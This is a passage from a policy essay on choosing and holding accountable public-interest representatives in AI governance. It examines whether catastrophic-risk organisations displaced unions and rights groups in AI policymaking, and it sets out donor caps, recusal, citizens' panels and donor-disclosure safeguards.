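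People who want to protect "humanity" can disagree about whom the word includes. Émile Torres, who co-wrote the history of the field with Beard, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many people who reject replacement by AI still want another species to take our place. They hope to merge with machines or upload their minds, and they regard the resulting "posthumans" as an extension of us. Torres strongly opposes these ideas and may overstate how many people hold them. But an organisation could sincerely promise to protect humanity's descendants and mean beings that most people would not recognise as their descendants.

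This matters for the seat because a trustee's duties depend on whom the trust is for. If a company asked permission to let an AI system run a country's economy with no way to reverse the decision, a trustee for future human beings would have a strong reason to refuse. A trustee who also counted AI systems as beneficiaries, and expected them to be far more numerous and happier than people, might see the same request as progress, and both trustees could truthfully say they were acting for the future.

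Under Thompson's theory, a trustee of the democratic process must oppose an irreversible handover, because it would leave later citizens with less control over their common life than we have, however comfortable they were. A referendum would not settle the matter, because a majority today has no right to take the decision away from every later majority. The lawyers' principle of optionality also supports keeping control, since a later generation could still choose to give it up but could not take it back after an irreversible handover.

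An authority filling the seat should ask each applicant to state in writing whether "future generations" means human beings, their technologically altered descendants, AI systems or some mixture, and what it would do if their interests conflicted. The authority doesn't have to settle whether machines can be happy before it fills the seat. An applicant that includes AI systems may have a serious moral case, but people's concern for their grandchildren doesn't justify giving it a seat reserved for the public.

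## Checking whose voices they displace

Rubenstein complained, among other things, that the foreign backers of the conflict-minerals law had displaced Congolese groups. An authority can look for the same pattern in an applicant's record, because guest lists, drafts and news stories survive.

### Counting who was there and who was missing

The investigator picks a decision that the applicant tried to influence and records who the organisers invited, who wrote the text, whom journalists quoted and which affected people were missing. It is harder to work out whether the missing people would have had a say if the applicant had stepped back.

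Suppose a committee hears ten witnesses on AI, two from catastrophic-risk organisations and none from a trade union. The two organisations displaced a union if one was next on the committee's list, but not if the committee would otherwise have called two more company executives. The witness count is the same in both cases, so counting witnesses is not enough to tell. Reserve lists, refused requests to testify and open letters from people who wanted to come can give some evidence of which is true.

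### Guest lists at Bletchley Park and in the Senate

Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 academic and civil-society bodies. At least six were catastrophic-risk organisations or their funders, including the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. About as many work mainly on rights or on harms that AI already causes, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The list also has 40 industry bodies but no trade union. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the industry bodies were headquartered in the United States.

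Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations said in a letter to the prime minister that the "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised", according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, helped to coordinate the letter, and its American counterpart, the AFL-CIO, signed it. UNI Global Union reported that the signatories also objected to the summit's subject, which they called "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of the most advanced systems.

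If the six organisations hadn't attended, the TUC probably still wouldn't have been invited, because unions seemed marginal to the subject the government had chosen. But the catastrophic-risk field may have influenced that choice. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. If so, they had helped to exclude the unions before any invitations were sent, and a guest list can't show that.

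US Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, with 165 guests in all, according to Fortune (2023). Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 44 people from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities among the first 108 guests. Thirteen of the first 127 guests came from unions.

Only one of the Senate's nine forums was about "doomsday scenarios". Of its 17 guests, one came from a catastrophic-risk organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, although professors such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell shared its worry. The AFL-CIO's technology institute also attended. Miller lists about 140 guests at eight of the forums, and by a narrow count only three came from catastrophic-risk organisations. With about 2% of the listed places, these organisations can hardly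 have displaced anyone.

However, guest lists don't show who got to speak. At the fourth forum, 16 guests shared two hours, or seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity, had no time to say more about bias in banking. Several people in the room told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had talked a lot, so if anyone displaced Harrison, it was a company.

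The lists also leave out senators' staff. Photographs of the first forum show at least two people whose salaries came from a programme that Open Philanthropy had funded.

### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, effectively created it in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. American law lets a nonprofit pay the salary of someone who works in a senator's office. By October 2023, the three senators leading AI legislation with Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

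Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and towards licensing rules that only the largest companies could meet.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme doesn't pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. But in a 2022 document it had said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

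Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, called this influence covert, which is too strong because Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Politico's reporting was also clearer about where the fellows worked than about what they changed. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips.

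Without Horizon, some of these offices might have taken fellows from TechCongress, a similar programme, and others might have relied more on lobbyists. Zwetsloot said governments need their own experts partly to withstand corporate lobbying. On that view, fellows mostly displace lobbyists. But a fellow who helps to choose a bill's subject also affects whose concerns are heard. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, warned that Congress might make only one attempt to address AI before losing interest.

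The Horizon Institute for Public Service has continued to grow. Its call for applicants, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, mentions more than 85 other fellows and alumni. An investigator could test the charge by comparing offices' bills and witness lists before and after a fellow arrived, and then comparing them with those of similar offices that never had a fellow.

Politico also described a case that looks more like displacement. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND, a think tank, circulated a detailed plan for licensing AI developers and said about 40 congressional staff had already seen it. That same month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. Alstott asked recipients to keep the document off the public internet, and RAND said this was because it wasn't final. The secrecy may have been innocent, but people who would have opposed the plan had no chance to answer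 it while staff were making up their minds.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers how to comply with parts of its AI Act. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. In the third draft, of March 2025, developers of the most powerful models had to assess only four risks:

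- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control over AI;
- harmful manipulation.

Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, objected that discrimination had been moved to an optional list, alongside privacy and child sexual abuse material.

At least some groups close to the catastrophic-risk field defended the people they might seem to have displaced. This looks like a clear case of displacement because the first three compulsory risks are central concerns of catastrophic-risk organisations. However, the rights groups had been in the process from the start, and two of the article's three authors belonged to the working group. They blamed corporate pressure. So did the signatories of the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), who feared that the experts were under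 huge pressure to cut the code down so that more companies would sign. Two of those signatories, The Future Society and Pour Demain, are think tanks that also work on severe risks from advanced AI.

Catastrophic-risk organisations may still have had an indirect effect. Defenders of the draft said it followed safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter's signatories said all but one of those frameworks failed to deal seriously with human rights and child abuse material. The frameworks concentrate on the dangers that catastrophic-risk organisations have publicised most. That focus may have passed from the organisations to the companies, and then into the compulsory list, without anyone excluding a rights group.

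The AI Act's negotiators also protested, in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). One of them, Brando Benifei, later told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final code, though the companies had won concessions too. WITNESS, a human rights group, called the final code a significant step forward but criticised the closed-door talks with industry during drafting.

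### The charge that extinction is a distraction

People can also lose attention while still being included in the discussion. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, warn that their products might wipe out civilisation. In this view, the warnings make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggest that only the products' makers can control them.

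The main evidence is timing. A 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. According to Kayser-Bril, von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later.

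This shows that a politician can warn of extinction and favour light rules at the same time, but not that the warning caused the leniency. Kayser-Bril also points out that executives who called for a pause in March 2023 didn't pause. But a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published that call, and a real pause would have cost AI companies a great deal. Companies can still use a warning that campaigners sincerely mean.

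In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues divided the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps. They found most of the steps unsupported, though they conceded that some distraction is possible. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold in a year, for example, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Examples like this show that present harms still got attention, but not how much they would have got otherwise. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the steps rather than rely on the verdict.

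### Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

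Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. They corrected for this, and an asterisk marks the effects that remained significant.

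| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study didn't reproduce it, and in every group people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't displace people's other worries. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, or about people outside the two countries.

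### Attention that runs out

The experiments measured public concern, and people can become more concerned about several problems at once. Someone can rate extinction a point higher without rating discrimination a point lower. But a senator has limited hours, so time spent on one subject leaves less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

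Evidence on how legislators spend their time is patchy. The Senate gave one of nine forums to extreme risks, and California still legislated on deepfakes, so neither case suggests that extreme risks distracted legislators entirely from other issues. The third draft of the European code is the best example of such risks drawing attention away from other issues.

Grants are harder to judge because a donor's money isn't a common pool. If Dustin Moskovitz hadn't paid for work on extinction, he might have bought more malaria nets rather than funded a civil rights group. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that AI ethics organisations have kept their funding. But the two sides are far from equal. Raji told Politico that civil rights groups were up against a better funded and better coordinated network. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report that many people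 who study algorithmic harms have struggled to attract attention and money, although the other side disputes the imbalance. Bristow and colleagues also point out that both sides support many of the same policies.

For press coverage, an investigator should count both the number of stories and their share of the total. Suppose newspapers ran 100 stories on AI risks one year, 80 of them about present harms, and 1,000 two years later, 400 of them about present harms. The share fell from 80% to 40%, but the number of stories about present harms grew fivefold. Whether that counts as displacement depends on whether talk of extinction caused the extra coverage or took up coverage that AI risks would have received anyway. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure this, and story counts alone could not show it.

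### A coalition and its demands

Catastrophic-risk organisations reply that they raised a subject others had neglected. Kayser-Bril's own evidence partly supports them, since the official documents of 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. They can also point to joint campaigns with unions, child-safety groups and churches, which gain from the organisations' money and contacts.

The broadest of these campaigns produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. The Future of Life Institute announced it in Hardin (2026), *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, and its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the meeting behind the declaration, which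 brought about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. Participants said Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had invited them. The institute left out the AI industry because its staff had seen companies come to dominate such meetings. At least 94% of those present approved each principle.

The partners played a real part in the project. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, missed the meeting but helped draft the text. She said her union could have pressed for child safety alone, but that an alliance would make lawmakers more nervous. Three of the five people Nguyen quotes by name on the project are from outside the institute. A union with its own members and income can also refuse a bad deal more easily than the Congolese groups could.

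The principles reflect some groups' concerns more than others'. Seven are about keeping humans in charge, including off-switches and a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. The institute was already campaigning for such a ban. Another seven protect family life and personal relationships, especially children's, which matches what the parents' groups and churches want. Fewer address workers' concerns. One covers sharing prosperity and another covers democratic support for changes to work, but none covers the right to bargain over AI, which the nurses' union had requested at the Senate's forum on work.

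None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or racial bias. The NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League are not among the organisations listed as signatories. They may have declined, or Tegmark may not have asked them. Outsiders can't tell, because the list of attendees remains private. This is a weakness in a coalition that claims to be broad, and publishing the list would be an easy way to address it.

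The institute also kept control of much of what followed. It commissioned a poll to test the principles after people at the meeting had agreed on them, and it is spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. The declaration's website sends people who want to join the movement to sign up with that campaign. The Future of Life Institute also had to correct its initial listing of the AFL-CIO as a signatory. The actual signatory was the federation's technology institute, a separate body, so the error made the coalition appear to speak for many more workers than it did.

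The partners therefore had a share in the declaration, while the institute decided whom to invite and paid for much of the publicity. An authority could fairly count the campaign as evidence that the institute can work with others, but it shouldn't treat the signatures as permission for the institute to speak for unions or parents on matters the declaration doesn't cover.

### Telling displacement from winning an argument

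Anyone who persuades a legislator reduces somebody else's influence, which is acceptable if the losing side had a fair chance to answer. The rights groups saw the European draft, attacked it in public and recovered some of what they had lost. If they had lost everything after the same debate, they could have objected to the result, but they couldn't have claimed that catastrophic-risk organisations had kept them out. The likely critics of Alstott's plan had no fair chance to answer because they couldn't read it.

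An investigator should look for control over who takes part and what they see. An organisation has that control when it picks the speakers, circulates drafts privately or pays the staff who decide whom to call. The case for displacement is strong if places were limited and people it left out had asked to take part. The case is weak if those people didn't want to take part, or if the organisers would otherwise have given the place to another company. The organisation's motives don't matter much, since it can displace people just as thoroughly when it is sincere.

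What the organisation did once it noticed who was missing also matters. If it passed its invitation to a union, or asked the organisers to invite one too, that is some evidence that it would share its influence. The authority can ask for examples and check them with the unions involved.

A single public-interest seat is scarcer than a place at any of these events. Before appointing anyone, the authority could ask the applicants it expects to reject which questions they would raise if appointed, then check how often the likely appointee has raised those questions unprompted.

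## Setting accountability terms in return for a seat

Even the best applicant for a seat may have a narrow membership, one dominant donor or a record of crowding others out. The authority can appoint such an applicant on conditions. Salkin's duties and Montanaro's ideas about accountability without elections describe how a good representative behaves, and conditions can make some of that behaviour enforceable.

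Ebrahim (2006), in *Placing the Normative Logics of Accountability in “Thick” Perspective*, quotes a definition of accountability as the capacity to demand that someone give reasons for their behaviour, the capacity to impose a penalty for poor performance, or both. The authority should test any proposed condition against this definition by asking who can demand an answer and what happens if the answer is bad. An annual report that nobody can question, and that has no consequences, fails both parts of the test.

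### Nine conditions and who would enforce them

| Condition | Who can demand an answer | Penalty | Charge it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish donors and their holdings in AI companies | Anyone | Bad publicity, or suspension for a false return | Hidden dependence |
| Cap on any one donor's share | An auditor | Loss of the seat if the share stays too high | Control by a few rich people |
| Recusal | Other parties to the case | Exclusion from that case | A donor's or employee's stake in a company |
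| Published reasons and dissents | Journalists, legislators, rival groups | Public criticism | Acting for people without telling them |
| Votes by members | Members | Dismissal of leaders, reversal of a policy | Leaders nobody chose |
| Outside panel able to object | Randomly chosen citizens | A second decision, with a public reply | A narrow social base |
| Complaints procedure | People harmed or shut out | An order to correct the harm | Displacement, damage to others |
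| Independent review | The reviewer | A critical report that counts at reappointment | Blind spots, poor work |
| Fixed term, removal and competition | Rivals and the appointing body | Loss of the seat | No way to dismiss the holder |

A cap on donations can be much harsher than it sounds. The most a donor may give is

other income × cap ÷ (1 − cap).

Suppose a group gets $6 million a year from one donor and $2 million from everyone else. If a cap limits each donor to a third of the group's budget, the group can keep only $1 million of the main donor's money, and its budget falls from $8 million to $3 million. To keep all $6 million, it would have to raise another $10 million elsewhere. A new cap therefore needs a transition period of a few years, or it will mostly remove the groups that do the most work.

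The cap should also cover donors who share an interest. If Moskovitz and Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic, each gave 30% of a group's income, the group would stay under a cap of one third per donor, even though 60% of its money came from people with a reason to want Anthropic to prosper. A second cap could limit the combined share from all donors with a stake in any company under oversight. Both caps should count money that arrives through intermediaries.

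Recusal works well for occasional conflicts. An employee whose sister works at OpenAI can leave the room when the authority discusses OpenAI. It works badly for a group whose main donor owns Anthropic shares, because strict rules for OpenAI also affect Anthropic's value. If the group withdrew from every such case, its seat would be empty for the most important decisions. The authority could name a deputy from a group with different donors, who receives the same papers and takes over when needed. But if the deputy would have to take over in most cases, the authority should probably appoint the deputy to the seat instead.

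Publishing the seat-holder's reasons, with a delay where companies' secrets are involved, would let outsiders see which side it took and why. Publishing dissents also matters because lawyers in the field argue freely among themselves but play down their doubts in front of policy-makers, as Bliss found. If two of the five people who set a group's position thought a rule was too strict, the public should be able to read their argument.

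Under tripartism, the seat-holder watches the regulator as well as the companies, so a regulator that has grown too friendly with a company would want to remove the seat-holder. An independent tribunal should therefore decide on removal, on grounds written into law. The regulator could also get rid of a seat-holder by refusing to reappoint it. The Welsh future generations commissioner avoids this problem by serving a single term, but someone who can't be reappointed has less to lose by doing the job badly. An open competition, judged by people the regulator didn't choose, seems a better compromise.

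### The record of international charities

International charities have faced these complaints for decades. *Accountability in practice* (Ebrahim, 2003) reviewed five ways in which they respond: reports and disclosures, evaluations, participation, self-regulation and social audits. Most of the effort went into "upward" accountability to donors, and much less into "downward" accountability to the people the charities served. Charities and funders also concentrated on short-term results and neglected lasting social and political change.

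Christensen and Ebrahim (2006), in *How does accountability affect mission?*, studied a nonprofit serving immigrants and refugees and found that donors' requirements did not necessarily help it achieve its mission. The study covers only one organisation, but an authority could easily make the same mistake as the donors, since it is also powerful and wants reports.

The INGO Accountability Charter was the most ambitious attempt by international non-governmental organisations (INGOs) to regulate themselves. Its members included Amnesty International, Greenpeace and Oxfam. By the mid-2010s, each member reported on 36 facts about itself and 20 measures of performance. An independent panel assessed the reports and published its feedback. The Charter also had a complaints procedure and could expel members, so on paper it could demand answers from them and punish them if those answers were inadequate.

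In 2014, 26 people who knew the Charter well gave interviews about how it worked. Sixteen worked for 11 of its 18 full members, and the other ten helped to run it. Thirteen of the sixteen admitted that their organisations had joined partly to ward off criticism. Six credited the panel's feedback with real improvements, and one organisation had set up an anonymous online system for whistleblowers within two years of receiving the feedback.

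But donors hardly knew the Charter existed, and none of the major ones made membership a condition of funding. Few people read the reports, even inside the organisations that wrote them. One interviewee asked whether a report with four readers could "even remotely mean accountability". Three interviewees, all from aid and development charities, doubted that the feedback had meaningfully changed their organisations. These interviewees all had an interest in making the Charter look good, so their complaints are probably more reliable than their praise.

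Campaigning organisations found the Charter less useful than aid charities did. A charity that digs a well can identify the people who use it, but a campaigning organisation may struggle to identify its constituents, especially when it acts for animals or future generations. Catastrophic-risk organisations would have the same difficulty. The authority could use a panel of ordinary citizens instead, provided nobody presents the panel as the organisation's true constituency.

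Oxfam's history shows how little such a scheme can do about serious misconduct. In 2011 Oxfam found that staff in Haiti had paid for sex, and several of them left, but it did not tell the public what they had done. *The Times* revealed it in 2018. Oxfam's international federation was a signatory of the Charter throughout. The official warning came in 2019 from the Charity Commission, a regulator with legal powers. The scandal also led to a Dutch proposal for an international ombudsman for aid, because charities' internal procedures were not enough.

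Weak enforcement is common in schemes of this kind. *Regulation by Reputation* (Tremblay Boire, Gugerty and Prakash, 2016) analysed 224 voluntary accountability clubs for nonprofits. Clubs were less likely to monitor members and punish violations if they had global membership or operated in the OECD's mostly rich countries. They were more likely to do so if they focused on fundraising or awarded a certificate. A worldwide code of conduct for AI safety groups, drafted in London or San Francisco, would have two features associated with weaker enforcement. In *Trust but Verify?*, Prakash and Gugerty warn that some schemes, which they call "charity washes", may exist to obscure information.

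The Charter continues as Accountable Now. Its independent panel still reviews every report and replies with a letter noting strengths and suggesting improvements, according to its *Accountability Reports* page. *20 Years In Focus* (2026), its programme of training and events, lists the panel among additional services for members. A group can learn a lot from a friendly reviewer, but a group holding a public-interest seat also needs a reviewer whose findings can lead to its removal.

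Some more encouraging evidence comes from *Comprehensive INGO accountability improves perceived effectiveness* (Hengevoss, 2023), a survey of more than 200 leaders of international charities in 21 countries. It suggests that broader accountability can make leaders think their programmes are more effective. But these leaders were judging their own organisations, and well-run charities may simply be better at both accountability and their programmes.

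Ebrahim explains these mixed results more sceptically, arguing that accountability tools are at least as likely to reproduce inequality as to overturn it, because powerful people choose what to measure. An authority that judged a seat-holder by meetings attended and forms returned on time would reward obedience. The authority could instead let trade unions, consumer groups and other likely critics write some of the reviewer's questions, such as whether the seat-holder ever raised a concern that its donors would not have.

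Regulators have their own reason to insist on such terms. Brakman Reiser and Kelly (2011), in *Linking NGO Accountability and the Legitimacy of Global Governance*, note that international regulators invite nonprofits in partly to look more legitimate, which can backfire if the nonprofits aren't accountable. Ordinary charity law leaves gaps in how charities answer for their mission, organisation and money, so Brakman Reiser and Kelly want regulators to act as gatekeepers, with accreditation, monitoring and enforcement suited to the nonprofits' role.

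### Reforms urged on effective altruism

Some of effective altruism's own critics have asked it to accept similar terms voluntarily. After *Democratising Risk*, Cremer sent funders a list called *EA Structural Reforms*, with thanks to Kemp for his comments. The reforms she felt fairly sure about included:

- legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers;
- a list of funding sources on every institution's website;
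- detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grantmaking;
- a 50% cut, within five years, in each institution's reliance on the movement's own funders;
- collective decisions on funding, also within five years.

Cremer wanted the last of these to begin with experiments. Groups advised by experts would use different voting methods to divide small pots of money. Randomly chosen effective altruists would review one existing committee's decisions. She was less sure about giving journalists full access to institutions, or creating a counter-foundation to pay for investigations of the movement and of other philanthropists. In January 2023, soon after the collapse of FTX, an anonymous group of effective altruists added a demand that the largest funders split into smaller, independent ones within three years.

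By late 2026 the movement had adopted the administrative reforms in part and had mostly left control over money where it was.

The movement has made some progress on whistleblowing. Effective Ventures, the charity group that housed several of its main organisations, had close ties to FTX, and the Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into the group's British arm. Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, lists the reforms that followed, including new board members, tighter financial controls, better checks on donors and streamlined whistleblowing policies. Many other organisations in the movement have whistleblowing policies. But a policy can be hard to use against the person who runs it. A forum post that The Nonlinear Library turned into audio describes staff facing this problem at an organisation whose leader treated them badly and controlled the whistleblowing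 process.

Conflicts of interest have had similar treatment. Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023), in *2023 project on reforms in EA*, produced advice on conflict-of-interest policies, boards and whistleblowing. The project took roughly two months of one person's time in total and could not make anyone follow its advice. Donald worked for the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which does have its own conflict-of-interest policy. *Further possible projects on EA reform* (Wise and Gooen, 2023) lists the ideas they had collected, most of which still needed someone to take them up.

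Organisations say they want a wider range of funders, but progress has been slow. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the Centre for Effective Altruism's strategy for 2025–26 includes plans to diversify its funding and make organisations more independent. But in December 2024, a popular forum post called diversification "nearly impossible" in the short to medium term for the movement's larger organisations. Coefficient, which the anonymous group wanted to break up by January 2026, is still by far the largest funder of AI safety. Some of the new money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which is not the kind of funder the reformers had in mind.

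Bottom-up control over grants has made the least progress. Since 2023, users of the movement's forum have voted on how to divide a small donation fund. Even if that fund reached $100,000, it would be about 0.012% of what Coefficient granted in 2025. At Coefficient, two people can approve a typical grant. Nobody seems to have set up the counter-foundation.

The funders gave reasons for their refusal. Moskovitz wrote that he had seriously considered collective decisions but couldn't see how to define the electorate. It is unclear who belongs to a movement, and anyone who wanted a share of the money would have a reason to join. Berger, who runs Coefficient, argued that the usual case for democracy supports giving control to a much wider public, not to a self-selected community. *The EA community does not own its donors’ money* added that expert grantmakers choose better than randomly selected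 members would, and that demands for collective control might drive donors away.

Another participant in the discussion gave the example that effective altruists have no more right to decide about malaria nets than the people in Kenya whom the decision affects. That seems correct, but it doesn't show that the donor should decide alone. Berger's argument supports a panel for a public-interest seat drawn from the general public rather than from the movement.

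### Votes, expertise and cost

Members of a catastrophic-risk organisation probably differ from the public in many of the same ways its leaders do. Any election among a seat-holder's members can therefore produce a leader they approve of without the authority learning anything about what the public wants.

Elections can also be cheap to capture. Suppose a group has 3,000 members, a fifth of whom vote, and anyone can join for $30. A company could outvote the existing members and choose the group's leader by paying about $18,000 for 601 new memberships. Moskovitz cited the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, as a group that had nearly suffered a hostile takeover.

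Many associations manage the risk that people will join just to swing a vote. The US Chess Federation admits anyone who pays, while some churches that elect their leaders require new members to take a few classes and be interviewed. A group with a seat could make new members wait a year before voting and refuse memberships that someone else has paid for. With those safeguards, members' votes are worth having, mainly because they let people inside the group dismiss a bad leader.

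A citizens' panel gives better access to people outside it. The authority would draw names at random and pay those chosen for their time. A small panel can easily leave out a minority. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including none of its members, and a panel of 24 has an 8% chance. The authority can reduce this risk further by reserving places so that the panel matches the population in age, region and education.

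Such a panel should have a limited subject, because experts will object that it could otherwise overrule them on things it doesn't understand. If a model evaluator finds that an AI system can guide a novice through making a virus, 24 citizens shouldn't be able to overturn the finding by vote. But if the evaluator then backs a rule that would delay new medicines by two years, the panel can fairly ask whether the added safety is worth the wait. Giving the panel a right to object but not to decide also limits the damage it can do. The seat-holder has to reconsider and answer in public, but can keep its position if it has good reasons.

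Small groups have a stronger complaint about cost. In the mid-2010s, the Charter charged €1,000 a year to organisations with less than €1 million in income and €25,000 to those with more than €1 billion. The fee was 0.2% of income for a group with €500,000, more than 80 times the share paid by any group in the top band, which was less than 0.0025%. Staff time probably cost more than the fee. If meeting the terms of a seat takes half of one person's working week, a group of six loses about 8% of its staff time and a group of a hundred loses 0.5%.

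If the authority ignores the cost of holding a seat, only rich organisations will apply, which in this field often means those that Coefficient funds. The authority could cover the cost with a levy on AI developers. It should fix the payment for the whole term before choosing the seat holder, so that nobody can reduce it to punish an inconvenient opinion. The payment should also count as public money under the cap on donors, because otherwise a small group could breach the cap by accepting it.

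### When a donor list invites retaliation

Disclosure can expose a group and its donors to powerful enemies. In 2025, for example, OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit over its planned change of corporate structure to send subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents) to nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation; the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies; and the Future of Life Institute.

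OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. It had some reason to ask, since Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But its demands went well beyond money. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money, but OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring.

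Johnston's reply suggests that routine disclosure of large donors could offer some protection. A company can't plausibly demand thousands of emails to find out who funds a group if a public register already lists its large donors. The subpoenas also show why the terms shouldn't require a seat-holder to name whistleblowers or every journalist it has talked to. The public needs to know who pays the group, but it doesn't need those names. The law that creates the seat should keep records of them, including any copies the authority holds, out of private lawsuits unless a judge finds a specific need for them.

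Governments can retaliate too. The Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026) accuses the Trump administration and its allies of threatening nonprofits with investigations, funding cuts, closed bank accounts and the loss of tax-exempt status. It also says the administration has turned the tax authority against groups it sees as opponents. The report is partisan. The Democrats published it in September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, and they present the whole pattern as a plan to undermine those elections. An authority should check each accusation separately before relying on it.

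Even so, a donor to an AI safety group had reason to be nervous that month, when senior officials were attacking effective altruism by name. People on both the left and the right fear this kind of exposure. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members, some of whom had lost jobs or received threats after their membership became known. In 2021 a conservative foundation won a case against a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names.

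California had promised to keep those donors' names confidential, but it accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential filings on its website. So private disclosure to the regulator isn't safe by itself. It also gives the names to a government that donors may fear. It would be better to give them to an independent auditor, who could see the full list, trace money through intermediaries, and publish only a certificate that the group had met both caps. The authority would have to trust the auditor, but whoever controlled the authority after the next election would not have access to the names.

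The public should still learn who the largest donors are, because they have the most influence. A rule covering donors who provide at least 5% of a group's income would name at most 20 of them and keep small donors private. Someone who gives that much to a group with public power has a weaker claim to secrecy than someone who gives $50. If a large donor faces a credible threat of violence, the auditor could withhold the name for a limited time and disclose that it had done so. An American authority would also need legal advice. The condition would apply only to a group that volunteers for a seat, which makes it much narrower than California's rule for all charities, but a court might not consider that enough to make it lawful.

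### Model terms for five levels of power

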